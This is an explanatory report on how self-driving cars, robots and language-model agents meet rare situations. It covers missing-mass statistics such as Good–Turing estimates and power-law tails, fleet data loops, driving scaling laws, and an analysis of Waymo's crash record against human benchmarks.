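# Rare situations in self-driving cars, robots and language-model agents: covered or routed around?

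## What a rare situation is, and the ways a machine can meet one

Self-driving cars, robots and language-model agents all act in surroundings that their developers cannot fully describe beforehand. (A language-model agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a company's internal systems.) These machines learn from examples, and sooner or later each of them meets a situation that the examples left out. These situations can look ordinary. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign on a pole fixed in the ground, and a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. The car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross, and then drive on. If the pole is instead loose and held by a road worker, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker flips the sign to "slow".

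The two signs come from *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a July 2026 essay by Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years. The most important clue is whether the bottom of the pole goes into the ground. Other clues help but aren't conclusive. The worker should be wearing high-visibility clothing, the roadworks may be round a corner, and a detailed map of permanent signs can be wrong or missing. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs each appear in any good set of training data, but the data may still lack this combination of them and the change in behaviour it calls for.

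Koopman accordingly defines an edge case as something under-represented in a system's training data, or missing from it. This report adds testing to that definition, so a rare situation is one that is under-represented in, or missing from, the system's training and testing, however ordinary it looks to a person. For example, drivers pass roadworks all the time, yet *ROADWork* (2024), which presents a dataset of work zones, reports that few appear in the common driving datasets, or even in the ones that researchers compiled for unusual scenes. The worker's sign could easily be unfamiliar to a car trained on those datasets.

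*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026), a set of slides, gives a few more examples. An elephant on an American city street is a new object. A pedestrian who is standing still while travelling at 20 miles per hour (on a scooter, say) is a familiar object with an unfamiliar attribute. The worker's sign belongs with the cases where context changes the right action, which are the hardest to list because combinations multiply quickly. There are 161,700 ways to choose three features from a list of only a hundred ordinary features of a street. Most of these combinations need no special treatment, but nobody knows beforehand which ones do. Engineers call the whole range of rare situations the long tail. It contains very many kinds of situation, each of them rare, which together make up a noticeable share of what a system meets.

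Researchers have not agreed on terms for rare situations. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, describes a proposal to use "edge case" for a single quantity at an extreme, such as very poor visibility, and "corner case" for several normal conditions that coincide, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking. The survey covers both because most writers use the terms interchangeably. The distinction does not affect the rest of this report.

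A system can fail in a situation that its training covered thoroughly, for instance because its planning code has an error or because a model with some randomness in its output happens to choose badly. This makes it harder to accept Koopman's argument that, unless the equipment was defective, a car that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case. If every failure counts as proof of a rare situation, nobody can find out whether rare situations cause most failures.

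### How often, how harmful, how new

How seldom a situation occurs, how much harm it can do and how new it is to the system are separate questions, but arguments about edge cases often conflate them. Ice is rare in a city with mild winters, but it is not new to a car that trained for years in a colder one. Koopman uses damp roads to show that a common situation can still be new. If the training data contain many dry roads and many wet ones, with little in between, the model has no good basis for handling a road that is still damp after rain, and may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet.

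How often a situation comes up also depends on how much driving is counted. Most drivers will never see a situation that occurs once in a million miles, but a fleet that covers a million miles a day will meet it about once a day. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, cites a definition under which a situation is "rare" if the designers never wrote it down but it occurs often enough in a fully deployed fleet to be a problem.

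Developers can change how novel a situation is to a machine, but not how often it occurs. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines a corner case by comparing all possible driving scenes with the scenes in the collected data. It distinguishes new objects in an otherwise familiar scene from changes that affect the whole sensor image. Under this definition, a case stops being a corner case as soon as developers add its data to the training set. The car may still behave incorrectly, however, and Koopman warns that retraining on a known problem does not always fix it.

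Safety engineers consider a situation's harm together with its frequency. The 2021 review takes its notion of risk from ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, which considers both the likelihood of a scenario and the severity of the injury that could follow. A situation a thousand times rarer than another, but ten thousand times as harmful, therefore contributes ten times as much risk. Rarity is thus a poor defence of a failure that could have killed someone, even if luck prevented the death. The harm also depends on which mistake the machine makes. Koopman imagines a student at a street corner with a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt. If the car stops for the shirt, the passengers lose a few seconds. But if the car discards its detection of a pedestrian in favour of the sign, it no longer allows for a person who might step into the road, and someone could die.

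### Covered or routed around

A system has *covered* a kind of situation when it handles new instances of it unaided, with an acceptable failure rate. It has *routed around* the situation when it avoids it, stops, or passes it to a human instead of handling it. For example, a car has covered road workers' signs if it waits correctly for them at sites it has never visited. It has routed around them if its operator keeps it off streets with roadworks, or if it pulls over and sends a picture to an employee. A car that treats a worker's sign as a fixed one, and sets off after a brief halt, has failed to do either.

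Both conditions in the definition of "covered" matter. A single success at one site is weak evidence of coverage, and weaker still if the site was in the training data. The acceptable failure rate depends on the harm a failure would cause. A warehouse robot that drops one soft toy in a thousand may have covered soft toys, but nobody would accept the same failure rate from a self-driving car around pedestrians.

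Slowing down does not by itself determine whether a situation was covered or routed around. Koopman recalls driving towards a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. The scene seemed odd, so Koopman slowed, looked again and saw that the dog was up on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin to see, which the car would have snagged. No one else helped, so by the definition above Koopman covered the situation, and slowing down was part of covering it.

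SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary for automated driving, includes a mixed case. A driverless car detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over, and stops. A person elsewhere looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car covered part of the situation by detecting the object and avoiding it unaided, but a human had to work out what the object was and therefore whether the trip could continue.

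We can sort such cases by asking whether the machine would have finished the task without the human. Here it would have sat in front of an empty bag, so the situation as a whole counts as routed around. A machine also routes around a situation if it avoids it altogether, as when a car delivers every passenger without help but never enters a street with roadworks.

The same categories apply beyond driving. A language-model agent that processes refunds for a shop might meet a customer who paid partly with a gift card that has since expired. The agent may have handled refunds, gift cards and expiry dates many times, but never together. If it works out the correct refund from the shop's policy, and does so reliably for other odd mixtures of payment, it has covered this kind of situation. If it leaves the request for an employee, it has routed around the situation by *escalation*, which means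 passing a decision to a human or another system because the first system is unsure or not authorised to make it. Sending the money to the wrong place is a failure, even if the agent's message sounds confident. Escalation is often the better choice because asking about an expired gift card does less harm than guessing wrong.

### Six responses

Developers try to cover rare situations in three main ways. The most direct is to collect more real-world data. A fleet records the worker's sign at many sites, and the developer trains the system on the recordings. A second is simulation, in which the developer builds the scene in software and varies the weather, the traffic and the worker's position, without waiting for the scene to occur on the road or endangering anyone. Some simulators are world models, which are learned models that generate how a scene would unfold.

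The third way is to use general knowledge, which doesn't require examples of the particular situation. A model trained on a broad range of text and images might infer what someone in a bright vest wants when they hold up a sign on a stick. People do something similar. An interviewee in Tech Brew (2026) said that new drivers can reason through unfamiliar scenes after about six hours of teaching, even though earlier experiences such as walking to kindergarten had hardly prepared them for driving.

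The remaining responses route around the situation, and one of them is to stop safely. The state that a system enters when it cannot go on is its *minimal risk condition*, which SAE International defines for vehicles as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed for the United Nations' rules on driverless vehicles, gives examples that include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. For an agent that works on a computer, the nearest equivalent is to halt before a step that nobody can undo, such as a payment.

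Another response is to limit the conditions in which the system operates. The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, places, weather, hours or tasks in which a system is meant to work without a human. In one example from SAE International's standard, a vehicle's domain is a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A tight domain rules out many kinds of situations, but not all of them. In another of the standard's examples, a driverless car meets unannounced roadworks inside its domain.

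The last option is human help. In *remote assistance*, a person at a distance gives advice or answers while the machine controls its own movement, as with the empty bag. In *teleoperation*, the person controls the movement directly. SAE International calls this "remote driving" and avoids the word teleoperation because writers use it for different things. The distinction matters for safety because a person who steers constantly needs a fast and dependable connection, while a person answering a question about a stationary car can take longer.

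In practice these responses overlap. A car may stop because it has reached the edge of its domain, request a way around from a human, and upload a recording that is used to train a later version to handle the situation without help. A company may therefore later cover a situation that it now routes around.

### What "Level 4" does and does not tell

People usually rank self-driving cars by level, on a scale that also comes from SAE International. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. A Level 1 feature controls either the steering or the speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both, but with either the human must watch the road throughout and step in when necessary. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its operational design domain. The human may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when the system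 signals, which it should do at least several seconds before it gives up control.

At Level 4, nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. The system does all the driving within its domain. If something goes wrong or the domain ends, the system reaches a minimal risk condition by itself. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) places the cars of Waymo, Google's sister company, at this level.

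A Level 4 car must be able to come to a safe stop unaided, but it may need a human's help to get going again. In SAE International's example, the car in front of the empty bag is a Level 4 vehicle. A car could therefore route around every rare situation it met, by stopping and asking for advice, and still qualify as Level 4.

A system's level also means little without its domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, according to the standard, because barriers keep almost everything unexpected away from them. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a much harder job. The level doesn't show how varied a system's surroundings are or how often it calls for help, and anyone comparing two systems needs to know both.

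### Why the last few cases matter

A system that needs a human for one case in ten thousand must still have one available. Suppose an agent handles ten thousand requests a day, and one of them requires a person. The company has saved nearly all of the labour, which may be all it wanted. But nobody knows which request will need a person or when it will arrive, so someone who understands such requests and has the authority to decide them has to be available. If the rate falls to one in a hundred thousand, a person is still needed but can cover ten times as many requests.

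Two things could change that. The system might cover so many situations that its remaining failures are acceptable, as some failures by human drivers already are. Or stopping might become harmless, so that an unfinished task can wait overnight or indefinitely. The second is plausible for an agent that sorts old invoices, but much less so for a car in a tunnel with passengers inside. Either way, much depends on the missing mass, the probability that the next situation is of a kind the system has never met, even after long experience.

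## How much stays unseen after a given amount of experience

The missing mass shrinks as a system gains experience, and a short calculation shows how. Suppose that every situation a machine meets belongs to one of many kinds, that a given kind comes up with probability p, and that situations arrive independently of each other. The chance that this kind has not come up in n situations is (1 − p)^n. The next situation is of this kind with probability p, so the kind contributes p(1 − p)^n to the chance of a surprise. Adding up all the kinds gives the expected missing mass:

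missing mass after n situations = sum over all kinds of p(1 − p)^n

The largest single contributions to this sum come from kinds of situation with a probability of about 1/n, which the machine had a fair chance of meeting but may have missed. Common kinds contribute almost nothing because the machine has almost certainly met them, and extremely rare kinds each contribute very little because they hardly ever occur.

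A delivery robot might meet one kind of situation, say a clear pavement, half the time. Five other kinds have a probability of 8% each, and ten more have 1% each. After 20 situations, the missing mass is about 16%. After 100, it is 3.7%, nearly all of it from the ten rarest kinds.

Engineers don't know these probabilities, but they can estimate the missing mass from a log by counting the kinds that appear exactly once and dividing by n, the number of situations in the log. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) gives the identity behind it. A kind appears exactly once in n + 1 situations with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)^n, since its one appearance can be in any of n + 1 places and it must be absent from the other n. Adding these probabilities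 over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds that appear once, which equals n + 1 times the expected missing mass after n situations. In the robot's case, a log of 100 situations should contain about four kinds that appear once, which gives an estimate of 4%. This is close to the true figure, and the engineer can calculate it without knowing that there are ten rare kinds or which ones are still to come.

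*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that no method of estimating the probability of unseen situations has a small relative error for every possible distribution. Good–Turing fails when each kind of situation is rarer than the last by a constant factor, but it works for heavy tails, the case that worries safety engineers. It also assumes that situations are independent, so ten minutes in one set of roadworks counts as one encounter, however many video frames the car records.

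### How fast surprises thin out

The robot's list of sixteen kinds would soon run out. A power law can model an endless tail instead. If we rank the kinds from most to least common, the i-th has probability c·i^(−a), where c is a constant and a is above 1 so that the probabilities can add up to one. A smaller a means a heavier tail.

After n situations, the machine has probably met the kinds whose probability is well above 1/n and missed most of those well below it. The dividing line is the rank r where c·r^(−a) = 1/n, so r grows in proportion to n^(1/a). Replacing the sum with an integral gives a total probability of roughly c·r^(1−a)/(a − 1) for the kinds beyond rank r. Substituting for r shows that the missing mass shrinks as n^(−(1−1/a)). Ben-Hamou and colleagues give the rigorous version, which goes back to the mathematician Samuel Karlin.

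The exponent makes an enormous difference. These figures come from putting a = 2 and a = 1.2 into the formula, constants included:

| Situations met so far | Missing mass if a = 2 | Missing mass if a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.069% | 11% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0069% | 5% |

If a car meets about the same number of situations in every mile, surprises per mile follow the same curve. With a = 2, a hundred times more experience cuts them tenfold. With a = 1.2 it cuts them only about twofold, and a tenfold cut would take a million times more experience.

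### More surprises from a safer fleet

Surprises per day equal the number of situations the fleet meets in a day times the missing mass. Suppose a company's cumulative miles and daily miles both grow a hundredfold. With a = 2, each mile is ten times less likely to bring a surprise, but the company has ten times more surprises per day. With a = 1.2, it has about 46 times more. When both quantities grow by a factor g, daily surprises grow by g^(1/a), so they rise for every value of a. They start to fall only when the fleet stops growing, or grows much more slowly than its cumulative miles.

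The rate of incidents per mile matters more to passengers than the daily count, which is what newspapers and city officials see. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 US cities that keep meeting situations they have no script for. A growing fleet could produce that headline whether or not it was getting safer per mile, so readers need the mileage as well as the incident count to tell which is happening. Expansion into new cities complicates the comparison, because situations that were rare in the old city may be common in the new one.

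### When new kinds keep appearing

All of this assumes that the probabilities stay fixed. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that, in that case, the missing mass can never rise and eventually approaches zero, provided that one could in principle list the possible outcomes one by one. But Koopman points out that the world is always changing. Manufacturers bring out new vehicles, cities redesign junctions, and people find new ways to behave in the street.

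The simplest way to model new kinds of situation that keep appearing is to assume they always make up a fixed share of situations. The missing mass then falls towards that share and stays there. Li and colleagues stress-test their statistics with a case in which 5% of sessions contain a failure unlike any before, so the missing mass stays at 5% from the first session to the ten-thousandth.

A much lower floor still matters. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is brand new and the rest follow a power law with a = 2. After about 48 million situations, the next surprise is equally likely to be a brand-new situation or an existing kind not yet met. From then on, further experience can at most halve the surprise rate, and the number of surprises per day grows almost in proportion to the fleet's size.

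### Has anyone measured the tail?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of a for kinds of driving situation, or a measured rate at which a fleet meets new kinds. A company with a good log could easily estimate a. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that, for power laws, the fraction of observed kinds seen only once converges to 1/a. In a log containing 1,000 kinds, a would be about 2 if 500 of them appeared once, and about 1.2 if 833 did.

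The closest published figure comes from *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and measured how far the real acceleration strayed from the prediction. Large deviations were far more common than a bell curve predicts. Beyond five standard deviations, the bell curve's probabilities were about 70,000 times too low on average. A power law fitted well across datasets from Waymo, Argoverse 2 and several others, although its exponent differed widely between them. This is good evidence of heavy tails in how abruptly vehicles move, but it doesn't give us *a*, because many different kinds of situation can end in the same hard braking.

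Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, sort motorway scenes into categories and calculate how many scenes a dataset needs before it probably contains every category. To allow for an unknown category, they have to choose its probability themselves, so the method assumes the probability of unseen scenes rather than estimating it. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) reports that 100% coverage is possible, under certain conditions, for more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. The researchers chose those categories, and the paper leaves the completeness of the data to future research.

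Part of the difficulty is that "kind" has no natural definition. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses data from wearable motion sensors. One dataset had 14 activities, which became 44 states when the researchers also distinguished the sensor's tilt, and 78 when they added how vigorous the movement was. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage for diagnosis codes in 275 hospital admissions. A high percentage is unsurprising with so few records and such fine divisions, but it does show that a company could make its missing mass look large or small by redrawing the categories. Li and colleagues suggest the more practical rule of counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it.

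At least one study has measured this for language-model agents. Li and colleagues took about 5,000 recorded sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents, had a language model identify the failures, and grouped these into 538 kinds. They then drew sessions at random and tracked the chance that the next one would contain a failure of a kind not yet drawn. It fell slowly, from around 15% to below 10%. Their method puts an upper bound on this chance that, unlike an ordinary confidence bound, stays valid even if a developer checks it after every session and stops as soon as it is low enough. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance was below 10%. This chance is the missing mass of failures, which is smaller than the missing mass of situations because an agent handles many new situations correctly. The method also ignores how serious a failure is, so it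 counts a deleted database the same as a clumsy comment.

### What a clean record proves

A company may not care how many kinds of surprise remain as long as none is fatal. Its evidence is then a run of miles without a death, which needs simpler statistics. If an event has probability p per trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials with no event, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

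*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In the US, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that it did no worse, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

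The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more frequent, so a few million miles can be enough to bound their rates.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025), a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, lists several problems with such calculations. Every software update or change in the surroundings might invalidate the miles driven before it. The human death rate also varies so much with conditions that a company can pick a flattering comparison. The problem of software updates is the most damaging for a system that improves through frequent updates, because strictly the company would have to start counting again after each one. Most of the old evidence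 probably still applies, but nobody has a good way to say how much.

### Koopman's ceiling

How much a company can learn from test miles depends on how many kinds of surprise its car faces. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, compares two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, it meets each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. In the same billion miles, it meets about 1,000 surprises, almost all different, which covers only about 1% of the kinds. Fixing them all only raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

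Koopman calls this limit the heavy tail ceiling. Both companies did the same amount of testing and fixed everything they found, but only one has a safer car. The Good–Turing estimate would distinguish the two cars, because almost no kind of surprise appears exactly once in the first car's log, while about 99% of the surprises in the second car's log are the only one of their kind.

Koopman's summary of the argument, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), concludes that simply driving, finding failures and fixing them might not work if the tail is heavy, and that cars will also need to detect when they encounter something unexpected. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that even after engineers have dealt with all known hazards, finding enough of the unknown ones may be unaffordable.

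Iterative improvement can make progress on a long tail that follows a power law, so the claim in *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, that it cannot handle long tails at all is too strong. Under a power law, some of the unmet kinds are always more common than the rest, and each round of fixes removes the most common of those left. Koopman's second car is an extreme case, in which every kind is equally rare and testing achieves almost nothing until the fleet has driven tens of billions of miles. Whether improvement under a power law is fast enough depends on a, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

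### Why learners have to memorise rare cases

A long tail also means that a model must memorise rare examples to reach the best possible accuracy, as Feldman (2019) shows in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. Feldman counts an example as memorised if the model gets it right after training on it but would probably have got it wrong otherwise. Engineers often regard memorisation as a defect, since the model may be fitting noise.

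Suppose a training set of n examples includes a single horse-drawn cart. Carts might appear in about one in n future scenes, in which case the model benefits from learning the example, or they might be so rare that it will practically never see another. The model can't tell which from one example. In a long tail, the kinds with a frequency near one in n together make up a substantial share of future scenes, so a model that ignores all its single examples will be less accurate than it could be. To avoid that loss, it has to memorise the single examples even though some will turn out to be useless.

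Feldman considers a case with 50,000 kinds, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and a training set of 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A model that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%. By the Good–Turing estimate, the missing mass after this training is also about 17%. Anything that limits memorisation, such as compressing a model, reduces accuracy, and the loss can be disproportionately large for less frequent groups. Developers who shrink a model to fit a car's computer should therefore test it separately on rare cases, because a good average could hide the loss.

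### Two assumptions that can fail

Reading the missing mass as a failure rate assumes that a machine can handle every kind of situation it has met. This is often false, because a single example may not be enough and even retraining can fail. Pal and colleagues partly allow for this by counting a state as supported only after some minimum number of examples. For a power law with a = 2, requiring five examples instead of one makes the unsupported share about 2.5 times larger. Getting back to the same level would take about six times as much experience, but the curve still falls at the same rate. Kinds that no amount of retraining fixes are a worse problem, because they add a floor to the failure rate, as a changing world does.

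The opposite assumption is that a machine can handle only situations it has encountered before. Feldman's result depends on a version of this assumption, because it concerns cases where the model cannot work out the right answer from its other examples. People constantly handle situations that are new to them, which Koopman attributes partly to an understanding of the world that lets them extrapolate. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, a 2025 paper, suggests that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them. If so, a car that had learned about hand-held signs and about horses might cope with a police officer directing traffic on horseback.

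This second assumption matters more when the tail is heavy. If a machine handles nine out of ten new kinds of situation correctly at first sight, its failures from novelty immediately fall to a tenth. Without that ability, the same reduction would take 100 times as much experience if a = 2, and a million times as much if a = 1.2.

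## Learning from more real-world driving

Developers can pick out the unusual moments in a fleet's recordings and give them extra weight in training, so a model doesn't have to learn from situations in proportion to how often they occur. A fleet might drive a very long way before it records a worker holding a stop sign, but a model can then train on that recording thousands of times. Engineers use the term "data loop" for this cycle of recording, selecting, training and releasing.

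### Where the loop loses a rare case

The loop begins with the cars' logs, which hold sensor recordings and the software's decisions. The logs lack anything the fleet never drove past, and companies also leave out some driving on purpose. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained Waymo's models only on drives by human safety drivers to keep the quality high, so the training data would have lacked any situation that only the driverless cars had encountered. Going out to look for rare scenes is slow. The dataset in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) took two years to collect and holds a thousand nine-second clips, or two and a half hours of driving.

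Nobody can watch all the recordings, so software flags moments that look odd, such as hard braking, a human taking over, or a large gap between what the model predicted and what happened. These triggers work well when events differ from the prediction or the car behaves abruptly, but badly when the car misreads a scene and carries on smoothly. For example, a driverless car that drives past a stopped school bus hasn't braked hard, and there is nobody at the wheel to take over.

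One flagged example is rarely enough, so engineers search the logs for similar ones. A common method converts each scene into a list of numbers, with similar scenes getting similar numbers, and retrieves the closest matches. But if the numbers don't capture the detail that matters, such as whether a sign's pole goes into the ground, a search for a stop sign held by a worker will return hundreds of ordinary stop signs.

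People or software then label the scenes. For *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) used software to label each manoeuvre from map data. They checked the labels and found that the rare discrepancies often came from peculiar or complex road layouts. These were too few to affect their results, which concerned typical driving, but they would matter more to a developer who cares about peculiar junctions.

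Ordinary driving dominates the data used for retraining. Naumann and colleagues' data consisted of 91.8% lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. Training reduces the average error, so a few unusual scenes barely influence the model unless developers repeat them or give them more weight. Too much repetition or weight causes other errors. For example, a car trained on thousands of copies of one roadworks scene may detect road workers where there are none.

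Before release, engineers run regression tests to check that the new software still handles saved scenes that the old software handled. These tests cover only scenes that somebody thought to save. The company usually releases the software to a few cars first. If those cars drive 100,000 miles before the full release, a failure that occurs once in a million miles has about a 10% chance of showing up, so the whole fleet will probably have the new software before anyone sees the failure.

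### What more data does for a driving model

Researchers describe the benefit of scale with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on data from about 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving. Each model saw five seconds of traffic and predicted the next eleven seconds of movement for eight road users. The researchers assumed that the error depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training examples D as follows:

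error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. A fixed amount of computation C must be divided between a larger model and more examples. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44, so a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples.

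The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation, and they needed more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because so much driving is uneventful that it takes a lot of data to cover the less common manoeuvres.

They also tested whether better predictions led to better driving. They adapted the models to drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, and counted a run as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training computation increased. A power law plus a constant fitted the results best, so failures would level off above zero if the trend continued. The researchers don't know whether the constant reflects real unpredictability in traffic or comes from overlapping training examples and simplified inputs. They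 caution that their range of computation was too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

Other groups have found similar trends. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes Naumann and colleagues' gains as roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the data improved performance by a similar amount. Their datasets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours, or nine doublings. At that rate, achieving the same gain again would take nine more doublings, to about 4.2 million hours. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fitted a curve to the results of small models that generate driving video. The curve predicted the error of a model eight times larger than any of them to within 3.6%.

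These figures are mostly averages over ordinary driving, so they barely reflect performance in rare situations. If a worker's sign appears in one scene in 100,000, a model that gets all of those scenes wrong will score almost the same as one that gets them right. Average error can therefore fall steadily for years without the car learning what to do at that sign.

The kind of driving data a developer adds may matter more than the amount. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) studied about 30,000 hours of driving and, according to a summary in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. *OpenLongTail* (2026) compares two sources of driving video and finds that scenes in which police officers or workers direct traffic are largely absent from one of them,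 Waymo's. Adding thousands of hours from such a source would do little to teach a car to follow a police officer's hand signals.

A fleet can also learn from the drivers around it. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users, and found that ten miles of watching others were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by a safety driver. If that holds for unusual scenes, a car could learn how to treat a worker's sign by watching other drivers obey it. But the same cars recorded both kinds of data in the same places, so the ratio could be worse for video from elsewhere.

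### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence of what a large fleet can achieve is Waymo's safety record. Waymo counts 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car, through June 2026. About 92 million of them were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

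| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The serious-injury figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance could change the result a good deal, and the 95% interval runs from about 85% to 99% fewer serious-injury crashes. The reduction in injury crashes also varies by type, with 96% fewer at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes.

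Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so they weight each area's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there. Waymo's own crashes come from reports that US regulators require, which cover even minor contact.

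The researchers then count vehicles in crashes, because counting crashes would be unfair to Waymo. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that crashes after 100 miles has done equally well, yet it would look twice as dangerous compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

Finally, they raise the human rate for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that people don't report to the police. This adjustment makes Waymo look better, but without it the benchmark would still be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo would have about 74% fewer. They don't adjust the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

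Waymo's own staff do this analysis, which is a reason for caution. But the company publishes the crash reports and mileage it uses, so others can repeat the calculations. The methods behind its current figures have also been through peer review, in a comparison by Kusano and colleagues that *Traffic Injury Prevention* published in 2025. That comparison covered 56.7 million rider-only miles and broke the crashes down by type.

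One objection is that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo beats a sober and attentive driver. Waymo says that nobody has good figures for how many miles such drivers cover. A related objection is that Waymo benefits from having newer cars than most people. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly answers this. It found that Waymo had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

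Waymo cars also sometimes drive empty, which reduces the number of people who can be injured. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. The benchmark can't adjust for the time of day, which affects crash rates. Koopman's objection about software updates also applies, since the figures combine years of different releases.

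The figures also don't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum for a fleet without a death, but that minimum is based on a national death rate that includes freeways.

Waymo's crash rate appears to have improved with experience. An older example on the same page gives 34 airbag crashes in the first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The current figures imply a total of about 80, so about 46 happened in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The rate roughly halved while the human benchmark hardly changed. More data is one possible cause, but Waymo also changed its software in other ways and moved into new cities over the same period.

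### Who gets the credit

The benchmark compares human driving with a whole service: the car, the limits on where and when it operates, and the remote staff who respond to its requests for help. Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely. The crash rate doesn't show how the cars would do without that help. They might strand more passengers without crashing more often, or they might make a wrong decision and hit someone.

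The operating limits are easier to adjust for, though only in part. Weighting the human benchmark by area and leaving out freeways makes it cover much the same streets as Waymo's cars. But if Waymo paused its service during a storm, the benchmark would still include that day's crashes.

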